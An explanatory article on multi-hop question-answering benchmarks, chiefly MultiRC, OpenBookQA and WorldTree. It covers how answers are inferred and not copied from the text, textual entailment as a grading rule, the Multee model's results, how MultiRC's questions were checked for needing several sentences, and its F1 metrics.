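# Multi-hop question-answering benchmarks with inferred answers: WorldTree, OpenBookQA and MultiRC

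## What the questions ask and where the answers come from

Multi-hop question answering tests computer programs with questions that are meant to require combining two or more separate pieces of information. Researchers train programs on fixed datasets of questions with known answers and compare their scores. In three such datasets from 2018, WorldTree, OpenBookQA and MultiRC, the words of the right answer often appear nowhere in the material that comes with the question. A program has to infer the answer or guess it, and it is hard to tell which it did from the answer alone.

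### Reading comprehension

These datasets grew out of reading comprehension exercises like those given in school. A program receives a text and a question about it, and researchers compare its answer with the answers people gave. They count correct answers because they can't observe understanding directly.

Early collections were small. One from 1999 had 600 questions at the level of American third to sixth grade, and MCTest, from 2013, had 660 short stories with four questions each. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) considered such handmade sets too small for training modern programs. Programs generated the big sets of the time by blanking out words in news summaries, but the researchers thought these too unlike real questions. Their Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*) held 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, received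 one paragraph at a time, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted each answer in the text. The interface blocked copying and pasting to encourage them to use their own words. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water that falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

An answer of this kind is a span, a continuous string of words copied from the supplied text. Spans are easy to grade, since a computer can compare the program's string with the highlighted one. They are also hard to guess, because a 100-word paragraph contains 5,050 different spans and the program gets no list of likely ones. But question writers can only ask for things the text states, which excludes questions whose answers it only implies. Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) gave this as a reason for dropping the format in *Looking Beyond the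 Surface*, the paper that introduced MultiRC.

Multiple-choice questions allow the correct answer to be worded in any way, and they are still easy to grade. The wrong options are called distractors, as are the irrelevant paragraphs that dataset builders sometimes add to mislead a program that guesses. Good distractors are hard to write, and the list of options gives a program information it would not have if it had to write its own answer. A program that picks at random among four options gets about a quarter of the questions right. Khashabi and colleagues also objected that when exactly one option is correct, a program only has to find the most likely one, which is a different task from deciding whether a given answer is true.

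### From one sentence to several

Programs improved quickly on SQuAD. By 2018 a strong one scored 83.1 on F1, which measures out of 100 how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. People had scored 86.8 in the original study. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) examined how much of the paragraph such a program needed. They drew 50 SQuAD questions at random and counted by hand how many sentences each one required. Of the questions that the paragraph could answer, 92% needed one sentence and 6% needed two. Percentages from 50 questions are coarse, but they are fairly close to what Rajpurkar and colleagues had found when they labelled 192 questions, 13.6% of which required reasoning over several sentences.

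Min and colleagues then retrained the program on only the sentence that contained the answer, and its score rose from 83.1 to 85.1. For most SQuAD questions, the rest of the paragraph didn't help and, if anything, made answering harder.

A program could therefore do well by finding the one sentence that best matched the question, and several research groups set out to write questions that would defeat this method. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gave SQuAD's reliance on single sentences as a reason for making a new dataset, and *What's Missing* (Khot, Sabharwal and Clark, 2019) described multi-hop datasets in general as a response to the same weakness. There was already some evidence that questions that drew on more than one sentence were harder. Khashabi and colleagues noted that a 2015 program correctly answered about 83% of MCTest's single-sentence questions and about 60% of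 those spanning several sentences.

Researchers call each step from one piece of information to the next a hop. In a standard example from Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, the question is which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in. The opening of the Wikipedia article on the gardens places them in Mumbai without naming a country, and a separate article places Mumbai in India, so answering the question takes two hops.

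Beyond such clear cases, the meaning of the word varies. In some datasets a hop leads from one document to another, and in others it leads between sections of one long document. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, tried to cover all of these with one definition. They call a question multi-hop when its answer follows from a set of two or more supporting contexts, which can be sentences, documents, images or database entries. Read literally, this includes questions that a single sentence can answer, since that sentence plus any other is also enough. The real requirement is that no single context is enough, which is much harder for a dataset builder to guarantee.

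*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) uses a stricter definition. It counts one hop for each distinct document a program draws on, however much it takes from each, and expects the answer to be a span from one of them. By that count, MultiRC would not be a multi-hop dataset, because each of its questions concerns a single paragraph. The looser definition, which is more common and more useful here, depends on intent. A multi-hop question is one that its author meant to need two or more separate pieces of information, wherever those pieces are.

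### The five datasets

In two of the datasets from this period, the answer appears in the text. HotpotQA has 112,779 questions that crowdworkers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In its simpler version, the program receives the two needed paragraphs shuffled with eight distractors. WikiHop, the source of the Mumbai example, has 51,318 questions, each with a set of Wikipedia paragraphs and a list of candidate answers that all occur somewhere in those paragraphs.

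In the other three, the answer may have to be inferred. MultiRC has 5,825 questions that each take several sentences of one paragraph to answer, and any number of the listed options may be right. *WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) presents 1,680 American elementary-school science exam questions, each with a written explanation of why the right answer is right. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduces OpenBookQA, which has 5,957 science questions and a shared "book" of 1,326 elementary science facts taken from WorldTree.

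| Dataset | Text supplied | Answer format | Questions | Are the answer's words in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two of them needed | Span, or yes/no | 112,779 | Yes, except for yes/no answers (6 in a sample of 100) |
| WikiHop | About 14 Wikipedia paragraphs on average | One choice from a list of candidates | 51,318 | Yes, and so are those of every wrong candidate |
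| MultiRC | One paragraph | Any number of right options | 5,825 (9,872 with those that failed the several-sentence check) | Word for word for about 35% of right options |
| OpenBookQA | No passage; a list of 1,326 facts shared by all questions | One of four options | 5,957 | They need not be |
| WorldTree | No passage; a store of 4,950 facts, and an explanation for each question | One of four options | 1,680 | There is no passage to search |

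Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested HotpotQA and WikiHop and found that a program which scored each sentence in isolation could locate the answer in more than half of the questions. They left WorldTree, OpenBookQA and MultiRC, which they also described as multi-hop datasets, for future work. They called these datasets "more complex to analyze" because the answers might not appear in the passage and might "simply be entailed by passage content". An entailed answer follows from the available information, whether or not its words appear there.

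Chen and Durrett counted their program as successful when the sentence it picked contained the answer. This test doesn't work when no sentence contains the answer, because the program has no correct sentence to pick and the researcher can't check its choice.

In the later datasets, the answer can follow from the text without being a piece of it. Rajpurkar and colleagues had already described SQuAD's span answers as entailed by the passage, and "gravity" does follow from the paragraph about precipitation, so entailment alone does not separate the two groups. CogComp's *MultiRC*, the dataset's official web page, gives an example that needs only a small inference. One sentence in a sixteen-sentence paragraph about play says, in effect, that games and sports can help children learn to follow rules, and the next adds that they also learn to work together. The question asks what human children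 learn by playing games and sports. One correct option, that they learn to follow rules and work together, combines the two sentences and does not appear word for word in either.

Chen and Durrett's phrase "passage content" fits only MultiRC well, because the other two datasets have no passages in the ordinary sense. OpenBookQA supplies a list of facts, which Mihaylov and colleagues state is generally not enough to answer the questions. One question asks which of four things would let the most heat travel through: a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon in a cafeteria, a cotton candy at a store or a Calvin Klein cotton hat. The relevant fact in the list is that metal conducts heat. As Khot and colleagues observed, this points to "metal" as the answer, which is not among the options. To choose the spoon, the reader also needs the common knowledge that steel is a metal, which is not in the list.

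WorldTree is even less like a reading exercise, because its exam questions come without any text. Annotators who already knew the right answers wrote the explanations, which average 6.3 short facts each and set out the steps that lead to the answer. A program given the explanation along with the question would already have most of the reasoning it needs. An entailed answer in WorldTree is one that follows from general knowledge of science and the world, much of which the annotators wrote down.

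Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2020), in *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension*, call HotpotQA "extractive" and MultiRC, OpenBookQA and WorldTree "abstractive", and give an example of each kind. The HotpotQA question asks when Erik Watts's father was born. One paragraph identifies the father as Bill Watts, another gives Bill Watts's date of birth, and the program copies the date. The WorldTree question asks for an example of a force producing heat, and the answer is two sticks getting warm when rubbed together. The explanation uses five facts, including that friction is a kind of force and that friction raises an object's temperature. It depends on friction, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

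### What a right answer leaves open

When a program correctly answers a question meant to require combining two facts, it may not have combined them, because some of these questions can be answered another way. A cue that gives the right answer without the reasoning the question was meant to test is called a shortcut, and shortcuts are common in multi-hop questions.

Anyone who knows that Mumbai is in India can answer the Hanging Gardens question from the name of the gardens alone, without reading or connecting any documents. The steel spoon question has a different weakness. The spoon is the only metal object in the list, so a program that ignored the question and picked the odd one out might well choose it.

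Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested whether HotpotQA questions require it. They built a single-hop program on BERT, a general-purpose language model that Google released in 2018. It reached 67 F1, about level with the best multi-hop programs of the time. They attributed this partly to questions that ask for a specific type of thing, which a program can answer by finding the only item of that type, and partly to facts repeated in the documents. They also gave the questions to people without some of the paragraphs that the intended reasoning required, and people still answered over 80% of them. The human result is stronger evidence that the questions often did not require multi-hop reasoning, because it cannot be explained by a quirk of neural networks.

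Thayaparan and colleagues conclude that, in general, accuracy on a dataset is a poor measure of the skill the dataset is named after, because neural networks are especially good at exploiting regularities that the builders never noticed. When the answer is a span of text, a researcher can investigate by checking whether the sentence containing it was enough by itself, or by removing that sentence and seeing what the program does. Researchers can't start this way with an inferred answer, because no sentence contains it.

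Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. A program that misses the spoon question may have failed to combine two facts, or it may have lacked the fact that steel is a metal.

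## When an answer follows from a text that does not state it

To mark an inferred answer as right, a dataset builder needs a rule for when a statement follows from a text that doesn't contain it. The usual rule is textual entailment, which researchers also study under the name natural language inference. They call the text taken as given the premise, and the statement tested against it the hypothesis. "John bought a novel yesterday" entails "John bought a book". The reverse doesn't hold, because the book might have been an atlas.

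### What a typical reader would infer

In 2005, the research network PASCAL held a competition that drew 17 programs for judging whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, wrote that a premise entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the second from the first, using a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. The wording that later became standard, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats, is that "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true", where T is the premise and H the hypothesis.

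The words "most likely" affect how pairs are labelled. One premise in the 2005 set mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers conceded that he could, in theory, have been badly wounded and died the next year, but they labelled the pair as entailed because the inference was very probable.

Logical consequence is stricter. A hypothesis follows logically only if the premise can't be true while the hypothesis is false, and the cardinal's death fails that test. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives another example that fails it. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" for ordinary readers, who know where Paris is, but logic alone doesn't rule out Paris becoming part of another country.

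In other ways, logical consequence is too broad. A text that contradicts itself logically implies every statement, and a handful of axioms implies every theorem provable from them. Korman and colleagues imagine someone who asks a search engine whether every non-prime whole number above 1 is a unique product of primes and gets back only a list of axioms. The list implies the answer but doesn't help the person who asked. Each step of the proof might be obvious to a reader of the step before, yet no ordinary reader would get from the axioms to the conclusion. Textual entailment, unlike logical consequence, therefore doesn't always hold across a chain of steps, which is awkward for multi-hop questions because their answers lie at the end of one.

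Korman and colleagues also found fault with the standard definition. "John entered a million-ticket raffle" makes it most likely true that John lost, but it doesn't establish who won. They proposed that a premise entails a hypothesis when a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, and not merely that it is probable. Khashabi and colleagues had objected to questions with exactly one right option on similar grounds. Korman and colleagues added that "typical" has to be defined relative to a group of readers. A chemist who reads that ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green can infer that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, but most people can't because they don't know that the two names refer to the same compound.

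### Turning a question into a hypothesis

A question is neither true nor false, so it can't serve as a hypothesis. The annotators for the 2005 competition therefore rewrote the question as a statement containing the candidate answer. For example, "What does Peugeot manufacture?" and the answer "cars" become "Peugeot manufactures cars". The sentence "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" entails that statement without stating it explicitly.

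Trivedi, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Repurposing Entailment for Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks*, applied the same idea to MultiRC and OpenBookQA. Let Q be the question, A a candidate answer, P the set of premise sentences, and H the statement made from Q and A. Then

Pr[A | Q, P] = Pr[P entails H]

The left side is the probability that A is right, given the question and the premises. The right side is the probability that the premises entail the statement. The equation is a definition and is not derived from anything. It reduces question answering to judging whether one text entails another. On MultiRC, where several options can be right, a program makes that judgement separately for each option. On OpenBookQA, it picks the option with the highest probability of the four.

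Rewriting a question and its answer as a statement introduces errors. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2020) compares automatic ways of doing this. For a question about which building four captives were inside, with the answer "CNN headquarters", grammatical rules produced "The four captives inside on Tuesday were CNN headquarters", while a neural network produced a correct statement. But when the answer was that about a third of a city's suburban commuters travel by bike, the network left out the proportion and produced a statement that suburban commuters travel by bike.

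Mishra and colleagues chose a mixture of the methods. On MultiRC, a program given these statements reached 81.2% accuracy, against 85.2% for one given the original questions and answers. On three other datasets, accuracy fell by less than two points. One likely reason for the larger drop on MultiRC is that more than a quarter of its questions call for yes, no, true or false, and these are hard to convert into statements. The rules could not convert a question that asked whether Alexander had set out to secure his northern fronts and had managed it, with the answer "Yes and yes".

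### Kinds of inference

Khashabi and colleagues had annotators label the reasoning required by 60 MultiRC questions. A large share required working out which words refer to the same person, thing or event. The simplest inferences only combine what two sentences state.

The question "What do human children learn by playing games and sports?" has two right options. One, as already shown, requires joining two neighbouring sentences. The other, "skills that they will need as adult", follows from the paragraph's first two sentences, which include humans among the young mammals that play and describe play as how they learn those skills. The reader also has to count games and sports as play. "Hunting skills" is a wrong option even though the phrase occurs in the text, because the sentence containing it is about big cats. A program that matched words would find this option more easily than either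 right answer.

Answering "Who is stalking Mary?" requires following a chain of references. The paragraph is a film plot, and its last relevant sentence, "He stalks Mary many ways", identifies the stalker only by a pronoun. Two sentences earlier, we learn that Emser survived, so "he" is Emser. An earlier sentence identifies the missing man as Timothy Emser, a kindergarten teacher, so "Timothy" is a correct option. "The man she hit" is also correct, but to accept it a reader must go back to the beginning, where Mary finds a bleeding man impaled on her jeep's bumper and hits him with a golf club. None of the five sentences that Khashabi and colleagues list as necessary states that the man in the garage and the missing man are the same person. Readers assume it because the story makes little sense otherwise. The answer is entailed in the 2005 sense, but it does not follow by strict logic.

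MultiRC also allows answers that state a number the reader must count or calculate from the text. In one paragraph, Dirk Diggler is born on April 15, 1961, leaves school at 16 and meets his friend Reed in 1979. The question asks how old he was when they met, and the options are 18, 16 and 22. Subtracting the years gives 18, which is marked as correct. The wrong answer 16 is the only option that appears in the sentences that give these facts. Diggler would still have been 17 if they had met before April 15, but 17 is not an option, so only 18 fits.

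The last kind applies a general rule to a particular case, and it is common in science questions. In one OpenBookQA question about what happens as a car approaches at night, the right option is that its headlights become more intense. The core fact, the science fact on which the writer based the question, is that a source of light appears brighter as it gets closer. The reader also needs to know that headlights are a source of light. Together, the two facts give a narrower rule, that headlights appear brighter as they get closer. The reader must then recognise "approaches" as getting closer and "more intense" as brighter. Mihaylov and colleagues argued that this last step from the general to the specific can be hard for a program even when only one fact is missing.

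### Where the premises come from

In the formula, P stands for whatever the answer follows from, and the three datasets differ in where it comes from. In MultiRC, P is the paragraph. Khashabi and colleagues told the people who wrote and checked the questions not to draw on background knowledge, so everything specific to the question should be in the text. The reader still needs general competence, such as knowing how to work out someone's age, which the paragraph about Diggler doesn't explain.

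In OpenBookQA, the text contains the core fact, and the reader has to supply the rest. Mihaylov and colleagues measured how much the rest matters by giving a program the right core fact for each question, so it didn't have to search the list of facts. It answered 55.8% of the test questions correctly. When they also gave it the second fact, as the question's writer had recorded it, the score rose to 76.9%. People score about 92%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the question writers' notes, which were often incomplete or only loosely related to the question, so the gap can't all be attributed to poor reasoning.

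The definition from 2005 allows for ordinary background knowledge, as in the example of Paris and France. Under it, "metal conducts heat" already entails that a steel spoon lets heat through, since any typical reader knows that steel is a metal. That fact is a missing premise only for a program that lacks it. The boundary between MultiRC and OpenBookQA is therefore a matter of degree, because both depend on what readers already know, though OpenBookQA does so by design.

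In WorldTree, the premises are explanations that annotators wrote afterwards, and the annotators had to decide how much to write. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a question about which characteristic would best help a tree survive a forest fire. The answer is thick bark. A science teacher needs only the fact that bark is a protective covering. A fourth-grader may also need to know that thicker objects resist damage better. For a five-year-old, the explanation has to add that fire harms trees and that protecting something means preventing harm. An even fuller explanation could state that protecting a living thing helps it survive.

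These versions correspond to the different groups of readers in Korman and colleagues' definition, because a short premise can entail the answer for a teacher but not for a child. Jansen and colleagues aimed for a level of detail between an explanation for a five-year-old and one from first principles. In WorldTree, "entailed" therefore means entailed for a reader who knows very little, and the annotators chose that reader.

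### One sentence at a time, or all at once

If answering a question comes down to judging entailment, a program trained to judge entailment should be able to answer questions, but the texts it was trained on are much shorter than the passages it would have to read. The two standard training collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, consist of sentence pairs. By Mishra and colleagues' count, the premises average 14 words in SNLI and 22 in MultiNLI. MultiRC's paragraphs average 252 words and about 14 sentences.

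Trivedi and colleagues considered two simple ways round this. Suppose f(premise, hypothesis) is the score that an existing sentence-level program gives to a pair. The first method scores each sentence separately and keeps the best result:

max over i of f(Pᵢ, H)

The second joins all the sentences into one long premise and scores it once:

f(P₁P₂…Pₙ, H)

In one example, the question is where Facebook was launched. The right answer, Cambridge, follows only from the first and third of the supplied sentences together. The second sentence is a distraction that resembles the statement "Facebook was launched in Silicon Valley". The maximum method uses only one sentence at a time, so it finds no good support for Cambridge and picks Silicon Valley. The joined method includes both necessary sentences, but it also includes the distracting one, which weakens the case for Cambridge.

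On multi-hop questions, the maximum method would fail even if f were perfect. When no single sentence entails the right answer, a perfect f gives that answer a low score on every sentence. The method can then succeed only through partial matches, such as a sentence that covers half of the hypothesis. Mihaylov and colleagues had already tried a program of this type on OpenBookQA without training it on the dataset. It paired each option with individual retrieved facts and returned the option with the highest entailment score. It got 24.4% of the test questions right, no better than guessing, partly because they had filtered out questions that a similar retrieval method could answer.

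Trivedi and colleagues' own program, Multee, uses the same sentence-level entailment network, ESIM, for two jobs. It first estimates how far each sentence alone supports the hypothesis and turns these estimates into weights. It then runs each sentence with the hypothesis through the network's lower layers, combines the results according to the weights, and passes the combination to the upper layers, which produce the final prediction. Sentences that seem irrelevant have less influence on the prediction, and two sentences that each give partial support can contribute to it jointly. ESIM was trained first on SNLI and MultiNLI, then on the question-answering datasets. The two simple methods had the same training to make the comparison fair.

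Two of the scores reported for MultiRC are F1a and exact match. F1a pools all the answer options and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted options that are right) and recall (the share of right options that the program accepts). Exact match is the share of questions on which the program judges every option correctly.

| Method | OpenBookQA, accuracy | MultiRC, F1a | MultiRC, exact match |
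|---|---|---|---|
| Multee | 54.8 | 70.4 | 24.5 |
| All sentences joined | 47.6 | 68.5 | 18.0 |
| Maximum over sentences | 45.2 | 66.7 | 19.4 |

On OpenBookQA, Multee scores seven to ten points higher than the simple methods, well outside the 95% confidence interval of 4.3 points around their scores. Its score is less impressive than this lead, because both simple methods score below the 49.6% that Mihaylov and colleagues had reached with a program given only the answer options, without the question.

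The MultiRC result is weaker. The interval there is 1.3 points, and Multee beats the joined method by 1.9. When Trivedi and colleagues replaced ELMo, which represents each word according to its context, with the older GloVe, which gives a word the same representation everywhere, the lead shrank to 1.2. F1a also has a high baseline on MultiRC. About 2.6 of every 5.4 options are right, so a program that accepted every option would score roughly 64. Exact match separates the methods better, and it shows that Multee judged every option correctly on fewer than a quarter of the questions.

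Trivedi and colleagues tested their system with parts removed. Without the earlier training on entailment, the GloVe version fell from 55.8% to 42.2% on OpenBookQA but only from 69.9 to 68.3 F1a on MultiRC. The sentence weights added about five points on OpenBookQA and almost nothing on MultiRC. Also showing the program which sentences annotators had marked as necessary added about one point on MultiRC. They suggested that the two benchmarks probably differ because the other sentences in a MultiRC paragraph are irrelevant but seldom point to a wrong answer, whereas OpenBookQA programs retrieve as many sentences for each wrong option as for the right one.

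Multee also had difficulty when the necessary sentences were far apart. It tended to focus on the most relevant one and miss the others. In MultiRC's development set, which is used to tune programs, more than 60% of the questions have at least two necessary sentences next to each other, so this difficulty often doesn't arise.

### Longer premises and smaller steps

Mishra and colleagues argued that a program trained only on one-sentence premises never learns to combine sentences, so they converted whole reading-comprehension datasets into premises and hypotheses and trained on those. They then tested each program on a dataset it had not seen. On MultiRC, where guessing gives 50%, a program trained on MultiNLI's sentence pairs scored 60.6% with the whole paragraph as premise and 61.7% with the paragraph split into sentences. A program trained on RACE, a set of school reading exams with passages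 of about 270 words, scored 77.4%. The MultiNLI program's accuracy also dropped sharply on premises longer than 150 words.

Premise length is probably only part of the explanation. RACE was the largest of the converted datasets, and its hypotheses came from the same conversion procedure as the test items, so the program had already trained on similar statements. Training on CosmosQA, whose premises average nearly four sentences, gave 48.8% on MultiRC, which is no better than guessing.

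Large language models have since changed the comparison with people. *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (2024) assembled ten datasets, emphasizing premises of several sentences, and again turned questions and options into statements. On two of the datasets that require complex, multi-step reasoning, including CosmosQA, a model outperformed the human annotators.

*Entailer* (2022) describes a different approach, in which a program answers a question through a chain of small entailments that a person can inspect. The researchers trained it on 4,175 single steps taken from the entailment trees of 1,313 multiple-choice questions. An entailment tree is a diagram that shows how facts combine step by step into the answer. The researchers also added examples in which people had judged separately whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. A false premise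 can still entail a conclusion, as "The moon is made of green cheese" entails that the moon is made of cheese.

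## MultiRC: questions that need several sentences of one paragraph

Each MultiRC question comes with a paragraph that should contain all the specific information needed to answer it. The builders could therefore check whether a single sentence was enough to answer the question, which earlier builders had rarely done. MCTest's builders encouraged workers to write questions that needed several sentences but didn't require it. Khashabi and colleagues cited estimates that about 25% of the questions in RACE needed several sentences, against 12% in SQuAD and 2% in a large collection made from CNN and Daily Mail news stories.

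The researchers collected 871 paragraphs of seven kinds. The largest group was fiction (277), including film plots and the children's stories from MCTest. The rest came from elementary-school science textbooks (153), news (121), Wikipedia (92), articles on society and law (91), reports on the September 11 attacks (72), and writing on history and anthropology (65). To remove texts whose sentences had little to do with one another, a program kept only paragraphs with 6 to 18 sentences, at least two connecting words or phrases such as "however", and at least two people or things mentioned repeatedly. The researchers then read the remaining paragraphs and removed any with formatting problems.

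### Writing and checking the questions

Crowdworkers did most of the remaining work in four rounds. First, five workers read each paragraph and wrote three to five questions each. The paragraph had to contain the answer, but no single sentence could be enough to determine it. For each question, the worker also wrote a correct answer and listed the numbers of the sentences needed to reach it, called the supporting sentences. The researchers dropped questions with fewer than two or more than four supporting sentences.

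The second round tested whether each question could be answered from a single sentence. The researchers paired each question with each of its supporting sentences, showed workers one pair at a time without the rest of the paragraph, and asked whether the sentence was enough to answer the question. At least three people judged each pair, and nobody saw two pairs from the same paragraph, since they might have combined information from both sentences. A question failed if a majority thought any one sentence was enough. The question about Dirk Diggler's age when he met Reed should pass easily, because one sentence gives his year of birth and another gives the year they met.

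This check can miss some single-sentence questions. Workers saw only the sentences that the question's writer had marked, so a question could pass even if an unmarked sentence answered it. They also judged the question before anyone had written the answer options, and a sentence that doesn't fully answer an open question may still be enough to pick the right option from a list.

In the third round, three workers wrote as many right and wrong options for each question as they could. Right options had to answer the question correctly and completely, while wrong options, such as the name of another character in the story, had to be hard to dismiss without reading the paragraph. The researchers corrected typos and removed duplicates, because repeated options might have given away the answer.

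The completeness requirement matters in a question that asks which two factors set United 93 apart from the other three planes hijacked on September 11. "The amount of time that passed before the takeover started" is a wrong option because it gives only one factor, although the time did differ. The right option also mentions the smaller number of hijackers.

In the last round, three workers looked for errors and selected every option they thought was right. When their choices conflicted with the labels from the third round, the researchers reviewed the question.

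### Lessons from the pilots

The one-sentence check did not work well at first. In a pilot with ten film plots, the researchers repeated the workers' judgements themselves. They agreed with the workers on 98% of the judgements about answer options, but much less often on whether one sentence was enough. The researchers suspected that workers were using background knowledge, or that a sentence with a lot of relevant information made workers think they knew the answer when they didn't.

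The researchers therefore told workers not to use background knowledge and encouraged them to guess the answer whenever they judged a sentence sufficient. Guessing probably made workers notice when they didn't have an answer, and their judgements improved considerably. The first pilot had also produced many ungrammatical questions, so the researchers limited the task to native English speakers. They ran a second pilot with 50 paragraphs, which confirmed that these changes helped, and then made a few smaller ones.

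Khashabi and colleagues then tried the check on about 60 MCTest questions labeled "multi-sentence". MCTest does not mark supporting sentences, so they paired each question with every sentence of its story. Workers could answer about half of the questions from one sentence. The sample is small, but the result is a strong reason not to rely on a question writer's intentions.

It also affects how to read the earlier finding that a 2015 program answered about 83% of MCTest's single-sentence questions and 60% of its multi-sentence ones. If half of the multi-sentence questions really needed only one sentence, and the program did as well on those as on other single-sentence questions, it would have answered only about 37% of the rest correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The true gap between the two kinds of question may have been much larger than the published one.

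### Questions that failed the check

In MultiRC too, writers often produced questions that didn't need several sentences, even with the improved instructions. Of its 9,872 questions, 5,825 passed the one-sentence check and 4,047, or 41%, failed. Khashabi and colleagues attributed the failures to honest mistakes and decided to release those questions as well, since they might be useful for other purposes.

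As a result, many MultiRC scores include questions that the dataset's builders did not count as multi-sentence. *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) lists 5,131 training, 953 development and 3,788 test questions. These add up to 9,872, so the standard split includes the failed questions.

The same applies to the best-known use of MultiRC, as one of eight tasks in *SuperGLUE*, a collection for comparing language programs. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) describe the questions as designed to require facts from several sentences. But their version has 5,100 training questions and 953 development questions. The full set also has 953 development questions, and far fewer would remain if they had kept only those that passed. Their test set has 1,800 questions because MultiRC's builders held back about 40% of the data and published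 it in stages. According to CogComp, the builders wanted to prevent researchers from gradually fitting their programs to one test set.

The University of Pennsylvania hosts a page for browsing the training questions, each flagged "true" or "false". The page doesn't explain the flag, but it probably records whether a question passed. In the first ten paragraphs, 74 of 128 questions (58%) are flagged "true", close to the 59% that passed overall.

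If so, the check was noisy. One story is about Marsha, who keeps a piece of spaghetti as a friend. The question "What day of the week did Marsha meet her noodle friend?" has the flag "true", but the same question beginning with "Which" has "false". The intended reasoning combines a sentence saying they met on spaghetti night with another saying that Marsha's family has spaghetti every Tuesday. But a third sentence says that a piece of spaghetti fell on the floor one Tuesday, and some readers would guess the answer from that alone.

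Another flag of "true" is harder to defend. The question is whether Christ seemed to leave the world, and one sentence in its paragraph reads "Christ seemed to have left the world." The question could have passed the check if its writer had marked other sentences as necessary, because the workers would then never have seen this sentence.

### The finished dataset

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 871 |
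| Questions, including those that failed the one-sentence check | 9,872 |
| Questions that passed | 5,825 |
| Average paragraph length | 14.3 sentences |
| Average number of options per question | 5.44 |
| Average number of right options per question | 2.58 |
| Average number of supporting sentences | 2.37 |
| Questions calling for yes, no, true or false | 27.57% |
| Right options that appear word for word in the paragraph | 34.96% |
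| Wrong options that appear word for word in the paragraph | 25.84% |

These figures come from the full text of Khashabi and colleagues' paper. The abstract in the publisher's online catalogue gives more than 6,500 questions on more than 1,000 paragraphs and a human score of 88.1 instead of 86.4. It probably describes a different version of the dataset, so the two sets of figures should not be mixed.

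The supporting sentences are often not next to each other, and on average they are 2.4 sentences apart. A program that reads only a sentence and its immediate neighbours will therefore miss some of the information it needs. Researchers have since also used the marks to check whether a program relied on the right part of the paragraph.

About 65% of the right options do not appear word for word in the paragraph, but not all of these require an inference. Some only rephrase a sentence, and an answer of "yes" is rarely in the text. Wrong options are also copied from the paragraph fairly often, so copying is a weak clue. Based on the averages in the table, about 55% of the options that appear word for word are right, compared with 47% of all options.

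Annotators labelled 60 questions, chosen at random from those that had passed, by type of reasoning. The labels covered reference (working out what a word refers to), arithmetic and logic, space and time, lists, cause and effect, paraphrase and contrast, and common knowledge. A question could have several labels. The researchers then subdivided the reference questions. Usually two expressions referred to the same person or thing, but a significant number of questions involved two mentions of an event, or one thing that belonged to a group mentioned elsewhere.

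Another question about United 93, on what was below average that day, depends on a reference of this less common kind. According to one sentence, the plane had only 37 passengers besides the four hijackers, and the next sentence begins "This was below the norm". The reader has to work out that "this" means the number of passengers. The number of hijackers is a tempting wrong option because a later sentence gives it as "only four", while the other planes had five each.

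### Why the number of right options is open

MultiRC leaves the number of correct options open so that a solver cannot succeed by elimination or by picking the likeliest option. A question with five options has 32 possible combinations of accepted and rejected options, compared with five possible answers if exactly one option is correct.

Because the number of correct options is not fixed, several of them can also describe the same answer. In one story, a character's severed head lies on the floor and Nepthys stands over the body with a bloodstained blue sword. The question is which weapon separated the head from the body, and "a sword" and "a blue sword" are both correct.

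The question about what children learn from games and sports has three options in the paper and eleven on CogComp's page. The eleven include "only learns to follow rules" and "only learns working together". Each contains something the paragraph states, but the word "only" makes it false.

### Two ways of averaging

The original paper scores programs in two ways, both built from precision and recall. For a question q, let A(q) be the set of right options and Â(q) the set that the program accepts. Then

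precision(q) = |A(q) ∩ Â(q)| / |Â(q)|

recall(q) = |A(q) ∩ Â(q)| / |A(q)|

The vertical bars mean "the number of options in". F1m averages precision and recall separately over all the questions, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The harmonic mean of two numbers P and R is 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either number is low. F1a pools the options from all the questions before calculating precision and recall.

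Two questions from earlier show the difference. "Who is stalking Mary?" has six options, two of them right, and the question about Diggler's age has three, one of them right. Suppose a program accepts all six options on the Mary question and only the right one on the Diggler question.

- For F1m, precision is 2/6 on the first question and 1 on the second, an average of 0.667. Recall is 1 on both. F1m is 2 × 0.667 × 1 / 1.667, or 80 out of 100.
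- For F1a, the program accepted seven options in total, and three were right. Precision is 3/7, or 0.429, and recall is 1, so F1a is 60.
- Exact match is 50%, since the program got only the Diggler question entirely right.

F1a is lower than F1m here because the program made all its mistakes on the question with the most options, and F1a gives each option the same weight.

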